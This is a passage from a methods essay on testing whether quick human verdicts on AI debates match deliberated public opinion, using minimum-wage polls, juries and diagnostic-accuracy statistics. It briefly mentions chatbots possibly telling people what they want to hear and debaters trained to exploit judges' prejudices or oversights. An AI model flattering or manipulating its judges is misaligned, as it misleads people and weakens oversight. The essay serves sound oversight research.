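Deliberation reordered people more than answering the survey twice did on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. But in 2022, about 35% of pairs reversed even in the control group, whose members just answered the survey twice, and deliberation added only about two percentage points.

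Small changes can produce some of these reversals. If two people both answer 7 and later answer 7 and 8, the method breaks the first tie arbitrarily and counts the pair as reversed about half the time. Many people probably also had no settled view on virtual reality. They likely have firmer opinions about the minimum wage, but organizers should measure this. A control group's average can hold steady for months while individual answers rise and fall.

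Asking people the same questions again, without any deliberation, also makes their opinions look more moderate. In the 2022 control group, the variance of opinions fell on 69 of the 71 questions, with a median fall of 6.8%. A fall of that size would account for about two-thirds of the homogenization in Luskin and colleagues' polls, if opinions there had a fairly typical spread. People who began with extreme ratings also moved towards the average almost as much in the control group as in the deliberating group. In America in One Room, the Democrats who began at 10 out of 10 on the minimum wage could change their ratings only by lowering them, so some of their fall to an average of 7.2 would probably have happened without the weekend of deliberation.

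Among people who deliberated in 2022, disagreement fell on 61% of questions and rose on the other 39%, so the discussions did not simply push everyone into agreement. Goyal and colleagues also see the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of just converging.

That is plausible, but τ could also be lower because each group moved as a block. If one group's members all move up and another's all move down, people change places in the overall ranking. Organizers can check by calculating τ separately within each small group. If τ is lower than in the control group there too, people were making up their own minds to some extent. If only the overall τ is lower, the groups were probably swaying their members.

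### Did reasons change people's minds?

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, examined who said what to whom in a 2004 online deliberative poll, in which 264 participants in 15 groups met for five one-hour sessions. Coders rated how well speakers justified each of 2,332 statements and noted whether the speaker was answering a particular person. Speakers gave at least some justification for almost 90% of statements directed at one person, but for only 69% of those addressed to the whole group.

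People who received more of these justified, personal arguments from liberal members tended to become more liberal on all four issues that Westwood tested in detail. Each such argument was associated with a shift of 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Arguments from conservatives were associated with smaller shifts in the other direction on three of the four issues. People who learned more facts were no more likely to change their opinions. Across nine questions, the average participant became more extreme on 2.4, less extreme on 2.2, and did not move on the rest, so there was no general shift toward the extremes.

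This suggests that arguments mattered, but not necessarily that their quality did. Westwood counted only justified statements when predicting opinion change, so the analysis doesn't show that unjustified ones would have worked less well. Westwood also notes that people are more likely to go along with a request when addressed by name, so part of the effect could be the pressure of being singled out in front of a dozen others. People also weren't randomly assigned to receive arguments, so speakers may have picked people who already seemed to be wavering.

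Random seating gives stronger evidence. Thompson and colleagues describe a study by Esterling and colleagues, who randomly assigned 2,793 people to tables of about eight at 19 American town halls. Participants responded to arguments about the topic, not to the ideology of the people at their table, and were most likely to change their opinions when they thought the discussion was well informed.

Opinions followed what people said in the discussions Goyal and colleagues studied among American colleges, where one of the proposals was a regional minimum wage. An AI model rated each statement from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). When a group's average rating was one point higher, its members' opinions typically shifted 1.6 points out of ten further towards support, and the opinions of those who stayed silent shifted 1.2 points further. When justification was also rated one point higher on a five-point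 scale, the 1.6-point shift rose to about 2.1 points.

The researchers conclude that well-reasoned arguments are more persuasive, but the AI model scored justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes" to support its point. A moving story about one bankrupt café would score well, even if few cafés went bankrupt. The study therefore can't separate sound reasoning from vivid storytelling, which might also mislead a judge in a short AI debate.

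The same study found no sign that new arguments were more persuasive than repeated ones. This fits poorly with the theory that groups polarize because members hear new arguments on their own side, and with the hope that deliberation works by revealing considerations people had missed. But the estimate was imprecise, and Goyal and colleagues caution that flaws in their measure of novelty may explain the result.

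### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer and colleagues look at the result of the discussion instead. If a group has reasoned well, they argue, people who share the same concerns should prefer similar policies, and people with different concerns should differ about policy to a similar degree. Their Deliberative Reason Index measures this in four steps:

1. Each participant ranks 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a handful of policy options. For the minimum wage, a statement might be "No full-time worker should live in poverty", and the options might be $7.25, $12, $15 and regional rates.
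2. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate two correlations: one between their rankings of the statements, and one between their rankings of the policies.
3. They measure how far apart the two correlations are. On a graph with one correlation on each axis, this is the pair's distance from the diagonal line, which equals the difference between the correlations divided by √2.
4. They combine the distances of all the pairs that include a given person into a score for that person, and combine those into a score for the group. Smaller distances give higher scores, and random answers give a score near 0.

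Suppose Ana and Ben's correlations are 0.7 on the statements and 0.1 on the policies. They share most of their concerns but disagree about what to do, and their distance is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. Ana and Cal's correlations are −0.4 on both. They tend to disagree, but their distance is zero because the index depends on how closely the two correlations match, not on how high they are.

The score changed a lot for the jury on the road through the Queensland rainforest. Before deliberating, its 12 members agreed much more about the underlying considerations than about what to do with the road, which Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading claims by both environmental and developers' groups. The score rose from −0.07 to 0.49 as people with similar concerns came to prefer similar options. It rose in 16 of the 19 deliberations the researchers studied. In a Swedish study with a control group,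 it rose in both deliberating groups but hardly improved among people who only answered the survey twice.

The researchers argue that conformity can't explain this. If people merely went along with the majority on policy, their preferences would converge while their concerns still differed, and the score would fall. They acknowledge that the score could rise if people conformed on both, but think this unlikely because participants answered in private and pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent.

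However, a like-minded group that agrees on both its concerns and its policies will score well on the index, so the groups in Boulder could have scored well too. The index also doesn't detect errors that everyone shares. If the briefing wrongly said that a higher minimum wage never causes job losses, everyone might form consistent opinions based on that claim. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that people could absorb an expert's framing without noticing, though they saw no sign of it in their data.

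The index is still useful for comparing ways of running a deliberation. Scores improved most when participants began by working out their own rules for the discussion. Without this preparation, expecting to influence policy directly seemed to make participants' reasoning worse on complex issues. Researchers who only want to check an AI debate can't offer such influence. This makes recruitment harder, but it might improve the discussion.

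### Would another group agree?

Participants could reason well and still reach a conclusion that depends on chance, such as who spoke first. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by having small online juries discuss a case by text. They later brought each jury back for a similar case but changed everyone's pseudonyms so that members didn't realize they had met before.

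Juries were as consistent as individuals deciding alone, although the researchers had expected early remarks to send the two discussions in different directions. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the study had 1,403 participants and that juries were consistent about 63% of the time. When the researchers combined individuals' answers without discussion, the verdicts were consistent only about 46% of the time.

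Hu and colleagues attribute part of this consistency to group polarization, because the discussion strengthened whatever majority a jury started with. If four of six members lean towards $15, they may win over the other two on both occasions, and the jury looks reliable because it exaggerates its starting opinion each time. The panels of identical AI judges in Carro and colleagues' debate experiments behaved in much the same way, with the minority giving way far more often than the majority. A jury's verdicts can therefore be highly repeatable and still be consistently distorted. Reconvening the same people also can't show whether a new sample would agree with them.

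For that, researchers need several groups of different people. Thompson and colleagues' three Scottish juries on wind farms come fairly close. The juries had the same task, format and facilitators, and mostly the same witnesses, but met in towns with different experience of wind farms. The table shows the jurors' average support for wind power, from −12 to 12:

| Jury | Nearby wind farm | Jurors | Start | After the information phase | End |
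|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberfeldy | Existing | 18 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Coldstream | None | 15 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | Planned | 14 | 0.4 | −6.6 | −8.2 |

All three juries became less favourable, so the direction of change was repeatable, but its size varied. The gap between the most and least favourable juries grew from about four points to more than ten. An organizer who had held only one jury would have reported mild support if it was the Aberfeldy jury and strong opposition if it was the Helensburgh jury.

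People in Helensburgh may have had good reason to react differently, because of a wind farm planned nearby, or a few forceful jurors may have swayed the others. One jury in each town isn't enough to separate these explanations. A second jury in each town would have helped, since local circumstances could not explain a large gap between two juries from the same town that heard the same evidence.

The Helensburgh jury also illustrates a quirk in how Luskin and colleagues define polarization. The jury began very slightly in favour of wind power and ended at −8.2, a far more extreme position. Under their definition, this shift would count as moderation because the jury moved away from the nearer extreme. Organizers should therefore report each group's starting and final averages as well as the polarization score.

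Simulating extra groups with AI would be cheaper than recruiting them, but it doesn't work well yet. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built AI agents from real participants' survey records and had them debate in 83 groups of six. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57% to 59%, but all four sets of agents ended with a majority against finishing them. On the whole, debating brought the agents no closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

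### Checks an organizer should run

For a deliberative poll on the $15 minimum wage, organizers can build most of these checks into the surveys they already plan to run:

1. **Sort the control group into imaginary groups.** Put its members into random sets of 13, as if they had met, and calculate homogenization and polarization for these sets and for the real groups. The imaginary groups show how much apparent change comes from asking people twice. Only the excess in the real groups can be due to the event.
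2. **See whether lopsided groups moved further.** If groups that started at 7 moved up and groups that started at 3 moved down, the starting mix affected the result. The imaginary groups are the right comparison here too, because extreme averages tend to drift back towards the middle on their own.
3. **Compare the groups' average shifts.** If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, the averages of groups of 13 should have one of about 0.8 by chance. A figure of 1.5 would mean that something within the groups, such as a persuasive member or a facilitator, was moving people together.
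4. **Ask about considerations as well as the policy.** Organizers need these answers for the Deliberative Reason Index. They should also have somebody read the transcripts of the groups that moved most, to see whether a sound argument or an unusual story came before the shift.
5. **Hold two separate events.** Instead of one poll with 500 people, organizers could run two with 250 each, with different experts and facilitators. If 8% of the variation in opinion lies between groups, chance could produce a gap of about twelve percentage points between the events, compared with about nine if the groups had no influence on their members.

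Organizers should choose these tests, and decide what would count as a warning sign, before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to discard a group because they dislike its conclusion. If opinions did shift more in lopsided groups, organizers can repeat the event with better-balanced groups. If the results of the two events differ by 25 points, organizers should publish both figures.

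## Comparing the verdicts with the deliberated opinions

No published study appears to have compared human judges' verdicts on AI debates with the results of extended deliberation on the same value questions. People have judged AI debates on factual questions, and AI models have judged debates on moral ones. A developer who wants to know how well quick verdicts on the minimum wage match deliberated opinions will have to run a new comparison.

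### The closest existing study

Hewitt and colleagues came closest, although their participants chatted with an AI system instead of judging a debate. Each participant talked to one of six models, for ten minutes on average, about subjects such as taxes, benefits, climate policy, voting rules and chatbots. The study's 65 proposals included a bond for every newborn and a $1,000 monthly grant for every adult, but none concerned the minimum wage.

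For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far the average rating moved during the chats and how far it had moved in the original deliberative poll. The two shifts tended to be in the same direction. Chance alone would produce an association this strong about 2% of the time for the proposals on US policy and 1% of the time for those on chatbots. The researchers found no association in the control group, which chatted about travel, but that group was a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect.

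The chats did not reproduce other effects of deliberation. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale, but in the chats it hardly changed. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the AI systems may have told people what they wanted to hear more often than a participant with opposing views would. An AI debate always includes an opponent, so it might narrow the gap more.

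A correlation between the shifts also doesn't show that chats and deliberation lead to the same opinions. Suppose a chat moved support for every proposal by a tenth as much as deliberation did. The correlation would be perfect, but where deliberation took support from 60% to 40%, the chat would leave it at 58%, still a majority in favour. The chat participants were paid online workers, while the polls had recruited different people between 2019 and 2023. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the polls, but it was one of the issues on which deliberation in Dallas had moved people most.

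In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt don't treat a perfect correlation as the goal. They explain that they have to assume a second random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. A model could also move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, they write, for example by giving faulty arguments or only one side of the story.

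They also plan to develop simulated users to test each new model cheaply, and to recruit people only when the simulation shows something unusual. Other results suggest this will be difficult. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gave five AI models the demographic profiles of people from America in One Room, had them read balanced briefings, and compared their changes of opinion with the real ones. On five questions about the opposing party, people's hostility had fallen by 0.21 points. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile, three other models' personas softened five to seven times as much as people had, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed. GPT-5.1's personas also moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47 policy questions.

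The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the people spent a weekend in discussion and the personas only read a text. But when GPT-5.1 and Gemini read articles about pasta, gardening and chess instead, their hostility ratings still fell by 0.75 points. For now, comparing debate with deliberation requires real people in both.

### One sample, three groups

Researchers should divide one sample at random. Suppose 1,200 people agree to take part in whichever activity they are given. They all rate the sentence "Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15" from 0 to 10. Researchers then randomly assign 400 to judge an AI debate, 400 to deliberate for a weekend, and 400 to a control group that only answers the surveys. Everyone rates the sentence again at the end of that weekend, so any news in the meantime affects all three groups alike. The judges also rate it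 right after the debate, which gives the quick verdict.

With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance. If few people drop out, and 60% of the judges but 48% of the deliberators end up in favour, the difference in procedure is the likely cause of the gap.

It is harder to show that two procedures agree than that they differ. A study with ten people in each group would almost never find a clear difference, but that wouldn't mean there was none. Researchers need to decide in advance how small a gap counts as a match. Suppose they choose ten percentage points. With 400 judges and 400 deliberators, chance could produce a gap of about seven points, or eight if deliberators in the same small group influence one another. If 51% of judges and 48% of deliberators favour the increase, true support could be anywhere from 5 points higher among deliberators to 11 points higher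 among judges. Because that range extends past ten points, researchers could not yet call the result a match.

Researchers should choose the questions before they see any results, or they may be tempted to drop the ones on which debate did badly. Ideally they would draw the questions at random from a list of the kinds the AI system will have to answer, because close agreement between verdicts and deliberated opinions on wages and taxes is only weak evidence that they would agree on euthanasia. Each question should be worded identically for all the groups.

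One of the questions could be about a related topic that nobody debated, such as whether states should set their own minimum wages. If the debate improved people's thinking about the issue, and not just about the debated statement, their answers to this question should also move towards the deliberated opinion. Carro and colleagues tried this with factual questions. Accuracy on a related question rose from 50.6% to 58.4% after a debate, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

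### Individuals and majorities

Comparing separate groups can't show whether one person would give the same answer after both procedures. Here, 60% of judges and 48% of deliberators favour the increase. If the opinions overlap as much as possible, 48% of people would say yes both times and 40% would say no both times, so 88% would give the same answer twice. If they overlap as little as possible, only 8% would. The two percentages are consistent with any figure in between.

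The first ratings can narrow this range. Suppose that among people who started at 9 or 10, 95% favour the increase after the debate and 95% of a similar group favour it after deliberation. Then at least 90% of these people would give the same answer both times.

To measure individual agreement directly, researchers have to put the same people through both procedures, which can cause consistency effects. A judge who has just sided with the $15 minimum wage may spend the weekend defending her verdict and repeating the debaters' arguments to her small group. Reversing the order doesn't help, because a verdict that follows a weekend of study is no longer quick.

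Language models show an extreme form of this. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* found that about half of its AI agents changed sides over three rounds of discussion, but far fewer did when the prompt included a one-line reminder of their starting position. When the researchers attributed an opposing argument to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched to that side. The researchers don't know why the agents behave this way, and people may be less suggestible. Still, it seems wise not to remind participants of their verdicts.

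A fourth group could judge the debate and then deliberate in small groups, separately from the other participants. Suppose 88% of its members keep their verdict. As with individual reflection, researchers need to compare this figure with the control group's, and the final opinions with those of people who never saw a debate. If 59% of the fourth group end up in favour, compared with 48% of the people who only deliberated, then 88% is too high a measure of how well the verdicts hold up.

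Majorities are easier to compare than percentages, but cruder. Results of 51% and 49% are nearly identical but give opposite majorities, while 51% and 90% give the same one. For a single question, researchers should compare the percentages. Comparing majorities makes more sense across many questions, particularly if a developer will train the AI system on one answer to each.

### From agreement to accuracy

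Suppose researchers use both AI debate and extended deliberation on 100 two-option value questions and record which side wins a majority in each procedure. The target is the side most people would endorse on reflection, which nobody can observe. Let *a* be the probability that the debate's majority matches the target, and *r* the probability that the deliberators' majority does.

With only two options, the procedures agree when both match the target or both miss it. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the rate of agreement is

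A = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

Solving for *a* gives

a = (A + r − 1) / (2r − 1).

If *r* is 0.8 and the procedures agree on 71 of the 100 questions, then *a* is 0.51/0.6, or 0.85. Someone who assumed the deliberators were always right would put the debate's accuracy at 71%.

A hundred questions are too few to estimate *a* precisely. Chance could move the agreement rate by about nine percentage points either way, which becomes 15 points for *a* after dividing by 0.6. The 95% interval for *a* runs from about 0.70 to 1.00, so the debate could be wrong on nearly a third of the questions or on almost none.

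Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 880 questions. If each deliberative poll covers one or two proposals, even 100 questions would require at least 50 polls, and organizers had run only about 160 worldwide by 2025. Researchers will probably have to reuse old polls, as Hewitt and colleagues did, or give each question less time than it needs.

The method also fails if the reference standard is barely better than a coin toss. With *r* at 0.55, a perfect debate would agree with the deliberators 55% of the time, and a debate that always missed the target would agree 45% of the time. No realistic number of questions would be enough to distinguish debates whose accuracy falls between these extremes.

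### Estimating the accuracy of the deliberators

The value of 0.8 for *r* has to come from somewhere. One source is a second deliberation on the same questions, with new participants, facilitators and materials. If the two runs are equally accurate and their errors are independent, they agree at the rate

R = r² + (1 − r)².

Agreement on 68 of 100 questions gives an *r* of 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An *r* of 0.2 would give the same result, since two groups that usually miss the target also agree often. To rule out 0.2, researchers have to assume that deliberation does better than chance.

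This estimate is uncertain too, because with 100 questions, an observed 68% is consistent with any *r* from about 0.71 to 0.87. Even if researchers knew that debate and deliberation agree exactly 71% of the time, *a* could be anywhere from about 0.79 to 1.00 given that range of *r*.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* proposes a similar step for medical tests whose results depend on expert interpretation. Several experts interpret the same data, and researchers use their disagreement to correct the test's estimated accuracy. This can correct for unreliability, which makes experts differ from one another, but not for a mistake they all make.

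Suppose both deliberations use briefings that ignore regional living costs and, as a result, miss the target on the same 20 of 100 questions. They still agree with each other on all 100, so the formula gives an *r* of 1.0, although the true value is 0.8. Using different organizers and sources makes such shared errors less likely, but no number of runs would remove a blind spot common to the whole country.

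### When both procedures make the same error

Shared error between the debate and the deliberation is more dangerous, because it makes the debate look better than it is. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the two procedures agree on 80 of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the formula gives an *a* of 1.0, a perfect debate. But suppose the debate also misses the target on all 20 questions the deliberators miss. Those shared errors count as agreement, so the procedures agree on only 60 of the other 80 questions. The deliberators are right on all 80, so the debate is right on only those 60, and its true accuracy is 0.6.

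If *s* is the share of questions that both procedures miss, the general formula is

A = a + r − 1 + 2s.

If the debate verdicts match the deliberated opinions on 71% of questions, and the deliberated opinions are right on 80% (*r* = 0.8), then the debate's accuracy *a* is 0.91 − 2*s*, where *s* is the share of questions both get wrong. *a* could be as high as 0.91 if the two never miss the same question, or as low as 0.51 if the debate misses every question the deliberators miss. Testing more questions would not narrow this range, because it comes from not knowing *s*.

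Judges and deliberators can share errors because they grew up with the same assumptions, or because an AI system helped prepare both the debate and the briefing. Shared errors also arise when some questions are harder than others. Suppose both procedures are always right on 50 easy questions and right 60% of the time on 50 hard ones. Each has an overall accuracy of 0.8, and they agree on 76% of the questions, but the formula for independent errors gives an *a* of 0.93.

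*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of the same effect. An existing test detects 50 of 100 infected patients, and a new one detects 80. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, the new test might detect 48 of the 50 that the existing test found. Researchers who use the existing test as their reference would then conclude that the new one finds 96% of infections. Statistical corrections don't necessarily help, since all the methods tested in the simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the two tests' errors were related.

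Adding a third procedure can help a little. The formula for independent errors is equivalent to

2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2r − 1).

If researchers also put the questions to people who reflect alone, they get three rates of agreement and can solve for the three unknown accuracies without a second run. Suppose debate agrees with group deliberation 71% of the time and with individual reflection 67.5% of the time, and deliberation agrees with reflection 65% of the time. The accuracies are then 85% for debate, 80% for deliberation and 75% for reflection.

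Medical statisticians develop this idea further with latent class models, which assume that no test is perfect. Some of these models also allow for errors shared by particular tests. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* covers five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. The best model allowed for related errors among three tests that use similar chemistry. Researchers working on value questions would have to guess which procedures share errors, and they would still miss any error common to all three procedures.

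Shared error sometimes produces an impossible value of *a*. For example, if *r* is 0.8 but debate and deliberation agree on 90% of the questions, the formula gives an *a* of 1.17, above the maximum of 1. Either the procedures share errors or the estimate of *r* is too low.

Adding judges doesn't remove errors that the judges share. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had AI models vote on which of two answers was better. One small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because it kept making the same mistakes. Panels that mixed different models also improved less than they would have if their models' errors had been independent.

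### What people thought before the debate

Researchers can learn little from 71% agreement until they know how often people would have agreed with the deliberators without the debate. If opinions before the debate already matched the deliberated opinion on 68 of 100 questions, the debate added only three matches. With the same *r* of 0.8, this means accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

Even that gain could be luck. Suppose the debates changed the majority on 15 questions, moving it towards the deliberated opinion on nine and away from it on six. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 60% of the time.

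Ranking procedures by final accuracy can also put them in the wrong order. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges were still far less accurate after a debate than the AI model Claude Sonnet 4, which answered 78.9% of the factual questions correctly. But debate had raised the people's accuracy, while the model's had fallen from 85.3%. Debate may have caused that fall, though it could be chance.

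Some debates may hardly change opinions. *Argumentative Experience* (Lease, 2024) reports an experiment on controversial topics that compared a debate among several AI personas with a system that retrieved material for two opposing stances. The debate did not move participants away from their prior beliefs. Verdicts from such a debate would match the deliberated opinion about as often as people's initial opinions did, so a developer could save money by skipping the debate and asking people for their initial opinions.

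The control group's second answers are a better baseline than the judges' first answers, because people change some answers when asked twice. Another useful baseline is a group that spends the same three minutes reading one short argument for the $15 minimum wage and one against, both written by people. If that group matches the deliberators as often as the judges do, the comparison shows no benefit from the AI debaters' replies to each other.

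### Agreement by chance

Some of the agreement may reflect the popularity of one answer. Suppose the judges and the deliberators each say yes to 75 of the 100 proposals. If their answers were unrelated, they would still both say yes to about 56 proposals and both say no to about six, agreeing 62.5% of the time. A program that said yes to everything would agree with the deliberators 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the debate.

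Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If E is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, which is what the program that always outputs yes gets. In this example, κ is (0.71 − 0.625)/0.375, or about 0.23. If both groups had said yes to only half the proposals, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 71% agreement would give a κ of 0.42.

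No fixed value of κ marks a good debate, because the deliberators don't fully agree among themselves. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how well AI judges agreed with people to how well people agreed with one another. On one set of questions, κ was 0.75 between the best AI judge and people, and 0.92 between people. On another, the AI judge's κ was 0.62, which was higher than the 0.56 between people. Researchers should likewise report the κ between debate and deliberation alongside the κ between two deliberations. Shared errors raise κ as well as plain agreement, because κ corrects only for chance.

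### Results by party

An overall match can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans:

| | Democrats in favour of $15 | Republicans in favour of $15 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an AI debate | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| After deliberation | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The overall figures are identical, but the debate left the parties 70 points apart and the deliberation left them 30 points apart.

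Researchers should also report results by initial belief, since the AI adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study affected mainstream and sceptical judges differently. But results for smaller groups are less precise. With 400 people in each arm, perhaps 130 would be Democrats, and chance could produce a gap of about 12 points between Democrats who judged the debate and those who deliberated. Researchers should choose a few groups in advance, because if they check 20, one will probably show a striking gap by chance.

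### Ranking debate formats

Because the estimate of *a* depends so much on *r* and on shared error, it may be safer to ask which of two debate formats is better. Irving and Askell argue for this kind of comparison in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. A finding that a format leads to the truth with 90% confidence might hold for simple tasks but fail with more advanced AI systems, while a finding that one format is reliably better than another seems more likely to last. Their main worry about such experiments is that they might show that a method works when it doesn't, and ranking two formats doesn't require claiming that either one works.

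The arithmetic supports them. If two formats face the same deliberators and all the errors are independent, then

A₁ − A₂ = (a₁ − a₂)(2r − 1).

Suppose a six-round debate agrees with the deliberators on 71% of questions and a three-round debate on 65%. The debates' accuracies are then 0.85 and 0.75 if *r* is 0.8, or about 0.76 and 0.69 if *r* is 0.9. The longer debate is more accurate as long as the deliberators do better than chance. With only 100 questions, though, a six-question difference could still be luck.

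Shared errors can make the less accurate debate format agree with the deliberators more often. Suppose the deliberators miss 20 of 100 questions. The six-round debate misses 15, including three of the deliberators' 20, so the two agree on 71. The three-round debate misses 25, but 15 of these are questions the deliberators also miss, so the two agree on 85. The three-round debate's agreement rate is 14 points higher even though it makes more errors. This could happen if a developer trained the debaters on transcripts of earlier deliberations and the debaters learned to appeal to the same prejudices that mislead the deliberators.

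Irving and Askell also stress that an experiment should test judges against debaters who are good at winning. A format may look fine with untrained debaters and fail once they have learned what hurried judges overlook. Researchers should therefore train the debaters in each format before comparing the formats. Finding that every format does badly would also be useful, because developers would have time to try something other than debate.

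### Reading matches and mismatches

When the verdicts differ from the deliberated opinion, the deliberators may be wrong. With the campylobacter tests, the reference standard made better tests look worse. The usual laboratory culture misses a fair number of infections, so when a newer test correctly detected one of these, researchers who trusted the culture would count it as a false positive. The latent class model estimated the sensitivity of two of the newer tests at 97% or higher.

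Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility for AI influence. An AI system might give people information that rightly sways them in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll. In the minimum-wage case, the debaters might point out that some families would lose housing or childcare benefits if their pay rose, which the deliberators never discussed.

Researchers can test this by swapping arguments between the deliberators and the judges. They give some deliberators the point about benefits, together with the best reply to it, and ask for new ratings straight away and a month later. If these deliberators move towards the quick verdict and stay there, the original deliberation probably missed something important. Researchers should also give some judges the arguments that moved the deliberators. A misleading argument could cause the same lasting change, so someone other than the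 AI system should check the facts and rewrite the argument plainly before anyone reads it.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The verdicts match the deliberated opinion, but opinions before the debate did not | The debate helped, or both procedures made the same error | Repeat the deliberation with materials from other organizers |
| The verdicts match, and so did opinions before the debate | People already held the view they reached by deliberating, so there is little evidence about debate | Add questions on which deliberation changes opinions |
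| Opinions matched before the debate, but the verdicts do not | The debate misled the judges, or it raised something the deliberators missed | Swap arguments between the groups |
| Neither matches, and the debate barely changed opinions | The debate was too short or left out what moved the deliberators | Compare the considerations in the transcripts and try a longer format |
| The judges know the facts as well as the deliberators do, but the verdicts differ | The groups weigh jobs against wages differently | Ask both groups how they made that trade-off |
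| The totals match, but the parties do not | Opposite errors cancel out | Report each party separately and don't count the result as a match |
| The totals match, but many individuals change sides | The debate predicts the population's view better than any one person's | Compare with how many people in the control group change sides |
| Two deliberations disagree with each other | The reference standard is too unreliable to judge the debate on this question | Run more deliberations or leave the question out of the score |
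| The verdicts differ, and the deliberators adopt them after hearing the debate's main argument and the reply | The debate was probably right and the deliberators wrong | Check the argument's facts, then repeat the deliberation with it in the briefing |
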